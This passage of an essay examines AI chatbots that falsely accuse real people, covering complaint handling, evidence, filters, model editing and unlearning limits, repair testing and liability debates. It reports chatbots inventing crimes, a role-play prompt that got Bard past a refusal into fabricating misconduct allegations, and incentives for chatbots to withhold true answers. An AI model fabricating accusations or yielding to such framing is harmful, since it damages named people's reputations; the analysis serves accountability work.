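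The least certain number in the example is the 75%. The EBU's study gives some idea of how much work careful review takes. The journalists received written and video briefings with examples of minor and significant problems, and each rated about eleven answers on average. Project teams then rechecked every significant problem the journalists reported, and a central team reviewed the data again. The organisers evidently did not trust a single reading, even by a briefed journalist with only a few answers to rate.

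The study does not show how many errors the journalists missed. The rechecking focused on reported problems, so any error they missed probably went undetected, and the true error rates may have been somewhat higher.

Editors at the invented news service work in worse conditions. They read far more texts, and on average 49 of every 50 are fine, which makes it hard to stay suspicious. The style also gives them little warning of errors. The Georgian broadcaster in the EBU's study observed that ChatGPT and Gemini in particular produced answers that read like polished news articles. An editor who is used to finding errors in clumsy copy may check smooth prose less carefully.

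A deployer can measure its catch rate by planting errors. A colleague puts an error in each of 20 accurate summaries, such as changing a charge to a conviction or swapping two people's names, and adds them to the queue without telling the editors which ones they are. If the editors catch 15, the estimate is 75%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Repeating the test over several months would narrow the range. The colleague must remove the five summaries the editors missed before they are published, or the test itself may defame somebody.

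## Handling a complaint and correcting what a model says

A newspaper that wrongly reports that a court convicted a baker can correct the article on its website, and everyone who opens the page afterwards reads the corrected version. A chatbot's deployer has no such page to correct, because the system composes a new answer to each question. An employee who tries the complainant's question may see nothing wrong, while the next user gets the accusation in different words. People who have already read the accusation usually never learn that it was false.

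A deployer therefore has more to do than an editor. It has to receive the complaint, save the evidence, check the disputed statement, stop the system from displaying it, repair the cause and test whether the statement comes back. Then it should tell the complainant what it did and, where possible, inform the people it misled. It should save the faulty answer before anyone changes the system, because otherwise its engineers may never find out what caused the error.

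### How Google handled the Munich complaint

In the Munich case, the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, demanding that it stop displaying the scam accusations and sign an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition. They also emailed the letter. According to LG München I, Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to a web form. The lawyers resubmitted the complaint through the form. On 10 February, a search still returned an overview with similar main points. On 24 February, 22 days after the letter, Google asked for more information.

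Google later argued in court that the complaint had not shown an obvious infringement and had not explained why most of the statements were false. This argument has some merit, since a complaint that addresses each accusation is easier to check. But an employee could have opened the law firm's warning that both overviews cited, searched it for the publishers' names and found nothing. That would have taken a few minutes and required no further information.

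A complaints route works if letters, emails and web forms all reach the same people, and if those people can switch off a summary themselves. It must be open to people who have never used the product, because the person a chatbot describes is often not a customer. The deployer can use a form to collect the question put to the chatbot, the answer, the date, the false statement and the evidence against it. If something is missing, the deployer can ask for it, but should not keep displaying the accusation while it waits.

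A company that licenses its model from a developer needs its own process for handling complaints. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) does not cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers, so someone defamed by a bank's chatbot should start with the bank. The bank also needs a contact at the developer, in case the error comes from the model.

### Saving the evidence and checking each accusation

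Google disputed that the Munich overviews had appeared, but the court accepted emails with the overviews attached and a printout of the entire first page of results as sufficient evidence. The deployer usually has better evidence in its logs, but may not have it for long. Under its policy, OpenAI deletes temporary chats within 30 days, and normally removes other chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them. A deployer should suspend deletion as soon as a complaint arrives, because one that takes 22 days to ask its first question has used up most of those 30 days.

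The checker then has to check each accusation separately. Google defended the overviews by pointing to bad customer reviews of the publishers. The Munich court found complaints in them about poor service and undelivered subscriptions, but nothing about customers being tricked into subscribing. It also noted that review sites do not usually verify what their users write. A checker who asked only whether the publishers had unhappy customers would have approved the accusation that they tricked people into subscribing.

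Some complaints will be false, and if a denial alone could permanently remove a summary, people with something to hide would soon learn to deny accurate ones. Hiding the summary while somebody checks the complaint seems a reasonable compromise. The ordinary search results stay visible, so the public loses little if the accusation turns out to be true, and the deployer can then restore the summary with the source that supports it.

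### Blocking names, accusations, sources and summaries

Blocking a name is the fastest measure. A program stops every answer that contains the name, which also prevents new accusations. But it stops true and useful answers too, and a user can get around it with a nickname or a description. Blocking works badly for people who share a name. If Microsoft had blocked only "Jeffery Battle", the educator's spelling, its system could still have described him under the convict's spelling. Blocking both would have hidden a real terrorism conviction. A business may not want its name blocked, because customers could become suspicious of a solar company that a chatbot refuses to discuss.

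A narrower option is to filter only the accusation. A second program checks each draft answer and blocks any that states that the attorney general has sued Wolf River Electric. The filter has to recognise meaning, because "faces legal action from the state" contains neither "attorney general" nor "lawsuit". It should also allow the true sentence "the attorney general has not sued Wolf River", even though it contains the suspicious words.

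Removing a source from the pages the system can retrieve helps if that source contains the error. In Wolf River's case, at least two of the cited sources were apparently accurate reports about other solar firms. Removing them would deprive people of real warnings, and the system could make the same mistake with the next report.

A deployer can also switch off summaries for particular queries. Google did this in January 2026 after The Guardian reported that its AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for a patient's sex, age or ethnicity. According to Storyboard18, the overviews disappeared for questions such as "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The Guardian then found that "lft reference range" still produced one. In other checks several hours later, none of the variations produced an overview, but Google still offered to answer the same questions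 in AI Mode.

It is unclear whether Google had blocked more queries in the meantime or the system had behaved differently. A spokesperson told reporters, "We do not comment on individual removals within Search", according to TechSpot. That policy makes it hard for a complainant to know whether Google has fixed the problem.

When a complaint concerns a false accusation, the better first measure is to switch off summaries for every query that names the person or firm, in all of the deployer's products. Blocking only a list of exact queries is nearly useless, because users can ask about a person in countless ways. Engineers can switch the summaries back on once they have built and tested a filter for the accusation.

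None of these measures fixes the cause of the error. If a bank's chatbot repeats an error from an uploaded file, the bank has to correct the file. If a search system merges firms that appear in the same article, it needs to check that the cited page makes the claim about the right firm. This check would also protect firms that have not complained.

### Why changing the model often leaves the claim accessible

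The developer can also try to change the model itself. Training a new one without the offending text is usually too expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper methods. Model editing changes a selected fact in a trained model. Unlearning trains the model further so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain text.

*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out three criteria for a successful edit, which are also suitable for judging a correction. An edit is reliable if the model now answers the original question correctly. It is general if the model's answers to paraphrases of that question, and to other questions that depend on the same fact, are also consistent with the correction. It is specific if answers about unrelated facts stay the same.

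The main weakness of model editing is generalisation, which the field agrees is extremely poor, according to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026). If a developer corrects which hospital a surgeon works at, the model may name the right hospital when asked directly, but name the head of the old hospital when asked who runs the surgeon's workplace. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports improving a well-known editing method's accuracy on such two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, or 96%. These figures imply a rise from about 16% to about 32%, so the improved method still failed on roughly two thirds of the questions. Edits can also become less reliable as they accumulate, according to earlier research summarised in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which is a problem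 for a developer with hundreds of complaints.

Unlearning has a similar problem. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) taught small language models facts about fictional authors and other material, then tried to remove selected facts in one language. They stopped when about 95% of the gain from that training was gone in that language, and tested up to 173 other combinations of language and script. Depending on the method, at least 90% of the gain was gone in only 18% to 71% of those combinations. In the worst language, 26% to 75% of the gain remained.

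In one example, the researchers used Hindi questions spelled in Latin letters to make a model unlearn the genre in which a fictional author writes. For those questions, the probability the model assigned to the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in Hindi's own script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. Results also varied between English paraphrases. After unlearning, the correct answer still had a probability of 0.827 when a request began "Tell me the full name", compared with 0.621 for a reordered question. Unlearning the facts in every language would close more of these gaps, but in the experiments it did more damage to other knowledge.

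A model can also learn to refuse a question without losing the answer. *Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to reply that it did not know certain facts. Its replies then rarely resembled the old answers, but the probability of those answers was still 0.79, down from 0.95 in the original model. For another method, a test for exact answers found no leaks, but the outputs still partly overlapped with the answers the model was supposed to have forgotten. A deployer that searches only for "convicted of embezzlement" could likewise miss "served time for stealing from her employer".

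These experiments used small open models, and large commercial ones may behave differently. The researchers also removed facts they had deliberately taught the models. An invented accusation could be harder to remove, because there may be no stored fact behind it. Nobody had accused Mark Walters of embezzlement before ChatGPT did. If OpenAI had made the model forget every text about him, it would have had even less information about him the next time someone asked, and might have invented something else.

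*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) described retraining as often impossible and unlearning as far from ready for use. The newer results give little reason to rely on unlearning alone. A developer that edits a model should also keep the filter, particularly because the edit may be lost when the model is replaced.

### Testing whether the accusation comes back

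A good test starts with the complainant's own question and then varies the wording. *SAUL* (2026), a study of unlearning, gives useful rules for this: a paraphrase should keep the exact meaning, change the sentence structure, and copy no more than three consecutive words. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used three different models to write paraphrases, and some of these produced answers that the original question no longer did. A separate model wrote the paraphrases used for training, so that the test would not include questions the model had already been trained on.

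For Wolf River, the questions should also include versions with the name misspelled, versions in other languages, and leading questions such as "When did the attorney general sue Wolf River?" Some should ask which solar firms the state has sued. If the answers no longer name the firms it did sue, the correction has removed true information.

Suppose the deployer puts 300 varied questions to the repaired system and the accusation never appears. If the true rate of repetition is *p*, the chance of 300 clean answers is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The test therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. The true rate may be zero, but if users ask 20,000 questions about the firm each month, the result is also consistent with up to about 200 repeats a month.

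For rare events, dividing 3 by the number of clean answers gives nearly the same limit. To lower the limit to one repeat a month, the deployer would need 60,000 clean answers, or three months of questions in this example.

The calculation assumes that the checker detects every repeat and that the test questions resemble the ones people ask. If the checker detects only 75% of repeats, the limit rises to about 1.3%, or 265 repeats a month. Difficult questions are good for finding gaps but may give a misleading rate, so the deployer should estimate the rate with a separate set of questions from its query logs.

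A test in which the accusation never appears may also fail to show that the repair worked. If only one answer in 500 contained the accusation before the repair, a test of 300 answers would have a 55% chance of finding none even if the engineers had changed nothing. The deployer should therefore run the same questions on the unrepaired system, without showing the answers to the public. If the accusation appears in 60 of 300 answers before the repair and in none afterwards, it has clearly become less common.

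Once the deployer knows which accusation to look for, it can use a filter to check all 20,000 live answers before users see them, instead of relying on samples. The deployer can measure how often the filter misses a repeat by feeding it many versions of the accusation, which is easier than waiting for the model to produce them.

In Munich, Google told the court that the disputed text was no longer retrievable after a revision by machine learning. The court accepted that the current overviews were different, but thought Google could not rule out that the old claims would return. It noted that Google had not signed the undertaking, which could have removed the legal risk of repetition. If a company's test allows for 200 repeats a month, the company has reason to hesitate before promising to pay for each one. But the alternative was a court order, under which each violation can cost up to €250,000.

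### The accuracy complaints against OpenAI

People in the European Union can also complain to a data-protection authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. This route suits people who cannot show that anyone else read the falsehood. Firms cannot complain this way, as the Munich court confirmed when it held that the GDPR did not apply to the publishers.

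The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two such complaints against OpenAI. The first, from April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. Fortune (2024) identified the unnamed complainant as Max Schrems, the group's founder. According to the complaint, he asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from producing the wrong date, and the company told him this was impossible.

The second case is much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) reproduces the answer, which said that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. No one had ever accused him of a crime. But the answer had his home town and number of sons right, which would have made the story more convincing to anyone who knew him slightly. When he complained, OpenAI sent a template reply. noyb asked the Norwegian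 authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine.

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that online search had since made the product more accurate. noyb agreed that ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer but, according to Dawn (2025), maintained that the false information was still in the system. That is difficult to verify, because the model may never have stored the story. A more useful test is whether the story returns when search is off or finds nothing. Search helps only with people who appear on the web, and Holmen probably appears there now mainly because of this case.

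A task force of European data-protection authorities found that warning users about errors helps them interpret a model's output but is "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

OpenAI's current policy, dated 24 August 2026, lets people request corrections through a web portal or by email. OpenAI promises to consider them "based on applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models". It is candid that models are difficult to edit, but it could also filter a specific accusation out of the model's output before it reaches the user. A regulator could well consider that a reasonable step even if perfect editing remains impossible.

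No regulator has decided either case. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the Schrems complaint, shows that the Austrian authority tried conciliation in May 2024 and concluded in September that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. The Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as pending in October 2026, two years and five months after the filing. The Irish regulator is also leading Holmen's case, which noyb listed as pending in November 2026, with no new entry since June 2025. The Munich publishers, by comparison, got an injunction less than four months after their first letter.

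### Telling the complainant and the people who were misled

A reply to the complainant should state what the deployer found, what it changed and how it tested the change. It should also admit that the claim could return and name someone to contact if it does. An apology alone is not much use. A claim that James Keene had a life sentence allegedly came back a year after he received an apology.

Press and broadcasting rules go further, because they also protect the people who read or heard the original. The Business Insider and Radio Caroline cases showed that neither deleting an article nor apologising vaguely is enough. Most AI companies just stop displaying the false text, which by these standards is closer to deleting an article without a note than to correcting it.

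The later overviews about the Munich publishers came closest to a correction, since they warned readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious firm. That would help a new customer, but someone who had read the January version would not learn from it that Google had made the accusation by mistake. Google could have solved this by adding a sentence saying that an earlier summary had wrongly linked the two, and showing it for a few months to anyone who searched for the shop together with "scam". The publishers might have objected to the reminder, so a deployer should ask the complainant first.

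A chatbot's old answers often still exist. OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, and the conversation about Holmen was still available when noyb complained. Walters argued that nobody can retract an answer from a finished chat, but a deployer could search its stored chats for the accusation and add a note directly below it. The note would reach only people whose chats already contained the falsehood, so it would not spread the story. Holmen's complaint also refers to notifying everyone who had received the output.

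Users may object on privacy grounds, since they never agreed to have their conversations searched for another person's name. An automated search for a single accusation is a fairly small intrusion, and no employee has to read the chats. The search is easier to justify when the complaint is about a murder accusation than when it is about a wrong date of birth.

### What a correction record should contain

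A newspaper's correction identifies the article, the error and the correct information. A model's correction record needs more detail because the same error can reappear in different words, in another product or after an update. The example below is invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The accusation, by its meaning | The state has sued the firm over its sales practices, in any wording or language |
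| The complaint | Letter of 2 March, with a screenshot of the question and answer |
| Evidence that it is false | Court dockets list no such case; the cited article concerns another firm |
| Cause | The system merged two firms named in the same article |
| Immediate measure | Summaries off for all queries naming the firm, 2 March |
| Repair | The system now checks that the cited page makes the claim about the right firm |
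| Tests | Accusation in 41 of 300 answers before the repair, in none of 300 afterwards |
| People informed | The firm on 6 March; notes added to 37 stored chats |
| Next test | Monthly, and after every change to the model or search system |
| When to lift the filter | If the state does sue the firm |
| Person responsible | A named employee who can switch the summaries off again |

The first entry matters most because engineers who have only the exact sentence from the screenshot may not test for paraphrases of it. The condition for lifting the filter is easy to forget.

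The record also proves that the deployer knew about the falsehood. This may worry its lawyers, but the complaint letter already proves it. OpenAI keeps an audit record of erasure requests to verify that it complied with them.

Each of these records puts a real name next to a false accusation, so a deployer should not publish them in full, even though newspapers publish their corrections. It should give the complainant a copy, and it could publish totals, such as the number of complaints it upheld, the median time until an accusation disappeared and the number of accusations that reappeared.

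## The arguments for and against using liability to improve oversight

Filters, reviewers and repeated tests cost money, and the people they protect are often not the deployer's customers. A bank, for example, earns nothing extra when its chatbot stops falsely describing a local builder as a fraudster. Supporters of liability want to give the bank a financial reason to prevent such statements. Critics expect the bank to respond by making the chatbot less useful but no more accurate.

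### Why making the deployer pay should lead it to take care

The deployer profits from the system's answers and controls where the system appears, which questions it answers and what checks an answer has to pass. It can usually prevent errors more cheaply than anyone else, because each reader would have to research the same claim separately, and the person described doesn't know what the system will generate. Making the deployer pay for the harm should lead it to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

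American lawyers call this comparison the Hand formula, after Learned Hand, a judge who used it in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose. A precaution is worth taking if *B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*, where *B* is its cost, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities of harm without and with it, and *L* is the size of the harm. Suppose a libel would do $1 million of harm, and a $10,000 filter lowers its probability from 3% to 1%. The filter prevents $20,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying.

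The argument is more complicated when several companies could prevent the same error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows the economist Steven Shavell in holding that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and that exempting one of several parties who could each reduce it leads that party to spend too little on prevention. A bank can restrict what its licensed chatbot discusses, but only the developer can retrain the model. If only the bank were liable, the developer would have little reason to improve the model unless the bank bargained for improvements.

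*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, raises the concern that blame may move from the AI system to its user, which can leave the victim with less money. It proposes joint and several liability among negligent deployers and users, so the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. The paper argues that this would lead companies to invest more in safer models and in insurance, though at a cost to smaller firms.

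### A worthwhile check that the deployer does not buy

The argument depends on deployers paying for the harm they cause, but in practice they pay only for the harm that leads to a claim, which can be much less.

In an example with invented figures, a deployer's system gives 10 million answers a month about named people. One answer in 100,000 contains a damaging falsehood, which makes 100 falsehoods a month. They do an average of $5,000 of harm each, or $500,000 a month in total. One falsehood in 200 leads to a claim, so the deployer faces an average of one claim every two months. At $400,000 per claim, including legal fees, it expects to pay $200,000 a month.

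An automatic check would halve the errors for $150,000 a month. It would prevent $250,000 of harm a month, so it is justified under the Hand formula. But it would save the deployer only $100,000 a month in claims, so a deployer that cares only about its own costs will not use it, and society will be $100,000 a month worse off.

The deployer would break even on the check if each claim cost it $600,000, but it would bear the full harm only if each claim cost $1 million, or 200 times the average harm. Punitive damages could in principle make up the difference, but American claimants often need to prove actual malice to get them, and a jury can hardly know how many other victims never sued. The new Restatement may increase the shortfall. According to John Goldberg's Jotwell review of Volokh's work, a preliminary draft from 2023 would give only nominal damages to some claimants who now receive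 presumed damages without specific evidence of harm.

Liability can also be too high. If one falsehood in 50 led to a claim, the deployer would expect to pay $800,000 a month for $500,000 of harm, and might buy precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. Nobody knows what share of falsehoods leads to claims, but Volokh's incomplete count of nine American lawsuits suggests that it is low.

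The James Madison Institute would rely more on the market to discipline providers, whose choices users and competitors can reward or punish. This may work for errors that annoy users, but it works badly when a chatbot falsely accuses a bookkeeper of embezzlement. The bookkeeper doesn't choose the chatbot, and the employer who does may never learn that the answer was wrong.

### What each liability rule rewards

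The same deployer behaves differently under different rules. The table leaves out the cost of defending claims that fail.

| Rule | Monthly cost without the check | Monthly cost with the check | Does the deployer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and every victim recovers their loss | $500,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, and one victim in 200 claims | $200,000 | $250,000 | No |
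| Negligence, and claimants can always prove the missing check was careless | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, and they can prove it half the time | $100,000 | $150,000 | No |

Under strict liability, nobody has to decide whether the deployer's design was reasonable, and the deployer benefits from anything that reduces successful claims, including methods that no court has heard of. But it also pays for errors that it could not reasonably have prevented, which may lead it to withhold useful answers. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes this as a dilemma, because strict liability pushes platforms to minimise illegal content but also encourages excessive caution. The US Supreme Court rejected strict liability for booksellers because too much caution would limit what the public could read.

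A negligence rule can lead deployers to take more care than strict liability does when few victims sue. A careful deployer owes nothing for the remaining errors, so the check saves it the full $200,000 rather than half. In the example, this advantage disappears unless claimants can prove at least three quarters of the time that leaving out the check was careless. Negligence therefore encourages precautions that an expert can explain to a jury more than improvements that outsiders cannot see.

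In a discussion for the Hoover Institution (2025), Volokh warned that foreseeable harm alone does not make someone negligent. The conduct must also be unreasonable, and a court has to consider how much liability would deter valuable speech. In the Hand formula, the burden of a precaution (*B*) includes the useful answers it blocks as well as the price of the software.

If deployers are liable only after notice, they have a financial reason to filter out accusations that have already been reported. Suppose 10 of the 100 monthly falsehoods repeat something the victim has already reported, and only these victims bring claims. A filter that stops 8 of the 10 saves the deployer $160,000 in claims but prevents only $40,000 of harm. The other 90 falsehoods do $450,000 of harm and cost the deployer nothing. A notice rule can therefore lead deployers to work hard at preventing repeats while doing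 almost nothing to prevent first errors. It also gives them a financial reason to make complaint forms confusing, unless courts count every letter that reaches the company as notice.

### Withholding answers about real people

Tyler Tone, who writes for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, thinks broad liability would make chatbots less informative. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026), Tone argues that a newspaper can review every sentence before printing it, but an AI developer cannot. To limit its liability, the developer would have to use imprecise restrictions, which might stop its chatbot from discussing whole subjects.

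Liability could lead companies to suppress true criticism instead of improving accuracy. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) points out that a company could avoid defamation claims by tuning its model to say only positive things about people. This may be easier than making the model accurate, because programs that detected whether a text was positive or negative already scored over 97% on a popular test, while automatic fact-checking remained unreliable. The positive model would be useless for learning about historical crimes, and it could hide true information about a sexual predator.

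The hypothetical deployer would also be tempted to withhold every accusation, true or false. If 1% of its answers contain an accusation and it earns one cent per answer, withholding them would cost it about $1,000 a month in profit and remove most of its $200,000 in expected claims. The check costs $150,000, so withholding would be cheaper even under a negligence rule that worked perfectly.

Volokh adds that an AI company probably can't reliably tell whether an answer concerns a public official or a private person. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, he explains that precautions meant for private people could therefore also soften answers about officials, although the law deliberately makes it harder for officials to sue.

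One reply is that newspapers publish accusations despite libel law because readers want them. A chatbot that refused to discuss a politician's conviction would lose users to one that discussed it, so the true cost of withholding is higher than $1,000. Refusals also don't remove all the risk. When Peter Henderson and his co-authors tested Google's Bard, it declined to say what Henderson was accused of, but produced detailed false allegations of academic misconduct when the prompt began by telling it to be "a great private investigator".

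Companies could also take narrower precautions. *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that a system could automatically recheck answers that appear to allege misconduct, or stop using quotation marks if it cannot verify quotations. Courts could treat these precautions as reasonable care without expecting systems to stay silent. This only partly answers the objection, because a company will choose the cheapest option, which may still be silence, and readers cannot sue over a true accusation they never saw.

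### Using complaints to suppress the truth

A deployer risks a lawsuit if it ignores a complaint but usually risks nothing if it hides a true accusation. A businessman convicted of fraud could exploit this by having his lawyer deny the conviction. Jane Bambauer raised this danger in the Hoover Institution's *AI And Free Speech*, a conversation with Volokh. She feared that people would use special blocks to falsely clean up their records, and that overbroad blocks would damage good answers to other questions.

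This has happened with older technology. Henderson and his co-authors cite Volokh's research on people who faked lawsuits and court judgments to persuade internet companies to remove information about them.

Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal would limit what AI companies must investigate by distinguishing fabrications from real disputes. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he would require a company to filter out an accusation when somebody shows that the quotation or prosecution behind it does not exist. But if the system accurately reports an allegation from a credible source and the subject disputes it, he is inclined not to make the company investigate.

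This distinction would stop the businessman if somebody checks the court records instead of just accepting the lawyer's letter. It would do less for an innocent person wrongly accused by a credible newspaper, because they would first have to get the newspaper to correct its story. The law could also penalise knowingly false complaints, but few users would be able to discover them.

### Small firms and complicated evidence

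Volokh worries that AI companies may be unable to get liability insurance. The richest could pay claims themselves, but new competitors might not be able to. At the error rate in the example, a firm that gives 100,000 answers a month would produce one falsehood a month and expect to pay an average of $2,000 a month in claims. Even if it could afford that average, a single $400,000 claim, expected about once every 17 years, could bankrupt it at any time.

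Insurance is the usual solution for small firms facing liability, if insurers will sell it. A developer can also build a check on the model's output once and supply it with the model to thousands of small deployers. Exempting small firms would be a poor alternative, because a job applicant rejected over a chatbot's false statement loses as much whether the chatbot belongs to a start-up or to Google.

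A related objection is that courts are bad at judging the design of AI systems. Volokh expects both sides to bring experts whom lay jurors will struggle to assess, which will be very expensive whoever wins. He notes that the law accepts this problem for other products, such as driverless cars, on the theory that innovation should not happen at the expense of the people it injures. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise argues that no new kind of law is needed, since a company can be liable when a defective design caused the publication.

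Some alleged defects are harder to assess than others. Nina Brown, a media law professor, has proposed treating chatbot defamation as a product defect. Margot Kaminski's Jotwell review of Brown's article lists possible defects such as training data full of falsehoods, a preference for sensational content and a failure to test. A jury can decide fairly easily whether a company tested how its system answers questions about invented lawsuits, but deciding whether billions of web pages were too unreliable to train on is much harder. Kaminski is unsure that the approach would survive the US Supreme Court's recent insistence on a speaker's state of mind.

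Bambauer would also require claimants in such cases to show that the alternative design reduces the harm they complain of without making other problems worse. That seems fair, and it would rule out a claim that the company should have refused to answer questions about people.

### Buying disclaimers and avoiding knowledge

A disclaimer is much cheaper than a check. If it defeated half of the legal claims against the hypothetical deployer, it would save the same $100,000 a month without preventing any falsehoods. Henderson and his co-authors predict that under a negligence standard, companies may invest in more warnings and argue that nobody could reasonably have relied on the answer.

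One reply is that courts should give general disclaimers little weight. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* already advises companies that disclaimers alone are insufficient. But Goldberg expects that a prominent disclaimer could still make judges and some juries doubt that the statement caused any harm, so it could reduce a claimant's damages even if the court gives it little legal weight.

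Rules based on knowledge create another bad incentive, because they would punish the companies that try hardest to improve. If a company is liable only when it knew of a falsehood, it may prefer not to check its model's output. It may even hesitate to train the model on corrections, which could later prove that it knew about the problem.

American law already has a partial answer, because deliberately avoiding the truth can count as actual malice. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a newspaper whose staff did not listen to tapes that could have cleared the man it accused. Bloomberg Government suggests that a detailed audit trail can also help a company by showing good faith, and may reduce punitive damages. But this offers little reassurance to a company that expects its records to look bad.

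A better solution is to judge a system objectively, by whether its designers used standard practices to reduce false speech, as Henderson and his co-authors propose. Liability would then no longer depend on what the company knew. The law can also require search records to be kept for a limited time, as Lidsky and Daves (2025) propose in *Inevitable Errors*, so that claimants can prove harm to their reputation. If this raised the claim rate in the example from one in 200 to one in 100, the check would save the deployer $200,000 a month, and the deployer would buy the check even under strict liability.

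### How far Volokh, Goldberg, Bambauer and Tone would go

**Eugene Volokh** supports liability, with reservations. He thinks AI companies should be at least as liable as bookshops, and so should have to act once they learn of a specific falsehood. He calls the choice about negligence "a hard call". In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, he considers what may be the best argument for immunity, that an AI answer can be a valuable first attempt at research, which the user then checks. According to Goldberg, Volokh compares this with the protection that many states give to reports of suspected child abuse, but rejects a similar privilege for AI. Officials know they have to investigate an abuse report, while many chatbot users don't check the answers they get.

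**John Goldberg** thinks Volokh worries too much about excessive liability. "The more reasonable fear may be too little", he writes, partly because many victims will struggle to prove their case. The worked example supports this concern, but only because it assumes that one victim in 200 makes a claim. Goldberg also expects Congress to protect the industry if a few claimants win, as it did with Section 230 in the 1990s. That prediction was plausible when he made it, but Congress may now be less willing to grant AI companies immunity.

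Jane Bambauer is more worried about liability than Volokh is. She thinks that because a few rich companies produce so much AI text, lawmakers may be unable to resist demanding unreasonable accuracy from them. *Negligent AI Speech* concludes that existing rules on who owes whom a duty of care could be too broad, too narrow or both. James (2023) quotes her suggestion to start by treating AI output like search results or mass media. Her essay mainly concerns physical harm, such as a wrong answer about a poisonous mushroom, so it is not an argument for immunity from libel.

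Tyler Tone opposes product liability and most negligence claims over what chatbots say. He compares a chatbot to a book or a stranger giving advice, and thinks users should treat general information as "buyer beware". That principle is reasonable for someone who asks how to fix a roof, but it doesn't apply to libel, because the bookkeeper did not ask the chatbot anything and had no chance to be careful. Tone also argues that reviewing every answer is impossible. This argument is relevant to libel, and it is a good reason to prefer negligence to strict liability.

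Lyrissa Lidsky, who is helping to draft the new Restatement, and Andrew Daves take a middle position. They want "breathing space" for hallucinations, which they regard as inevitable and sometimes desirable. They would hold a company liable only as a distributor if it warned its users and kept the required records. Their proposal would make claims easier to prove, but it would give the company little reason to prevent the first false answer about somebody.

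### A duty to investigate and correct

American credit agencies once used many of the defences that AI companies use now. The Regulatory Review's *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability*, by the business professor James Andrews, recounts that the agencies described themselves as passive compilers who could not verify their sources. Courts often agreed. In 1970 Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which required the agencies to use "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", disclose their sources, and reinvestigate or delete disputed items. The Act also let people sue without proving malice.

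According to Andrews, the agencies soon stopped using unverifiable gossip from neighbours and employers about people's character, and the disruption critics had predicted did not happen. In 1996 Congress added duties for the businesses that supplied the data, because many errors began with them.

A similar law for AI would require a deployer to investigate when a builder disputes a fraud accusation, and to block the accusation if it found no support. This would help people who want a correction more than money. The comparison is weaker technically, because a credit agency can delete a false entry from someone's file, but a chatbot has no such file. Andrews also wants traceable sources, which is realistic for a search summary but difficult for claims that come from a model's training on scraped web pages.

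### Safe harbours and public regulation

Henderson and his co-authors want a safe harbour that protects companies from liability if they follow best practices for reducing false speech. If the check were one of the required practices, the hypothetical deployer would pay $150,000 to avoid $200,000 in claims, and no jury would have to assess the check's design. But the victims of the remaining 50 falsehoods would get no compensation for $250,000 of harm, and the company would have little reason to do more than the rules required. Ending the safe harbour when a company ignores a complaint could reduce both problems.

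It would also need a good audit. If a system produced one damaging falsehood per 100,000 answers, an auditor who read 10,000 random answers would have about a 90% chance of finding none. If it produced ten times as many, the chance would still be 37%. Auditors would have to concentrate on risky questions, such as those about crimes and lawsuits, and keep the exact questions secret so that companies could not prepare for them.

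Regulators can act even when the victim never discovers the statement. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) considers using American law on deceptive practices against chatbots, for example when a mortgage company's chatbot misstates repayment terms. That law mainly protects the customer who relies on the answer, so it fits the case of the passenger misled by Air Canada better than the bookkeeper's. European privacy law protects the person the statement describes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that Sweden's data-protection authority treats the duty of accuracy as a practical tool against hallucinations. However, a regulator's powers help little if it takes years to use them, as the slow progress of the complaints against OpenAI shows.

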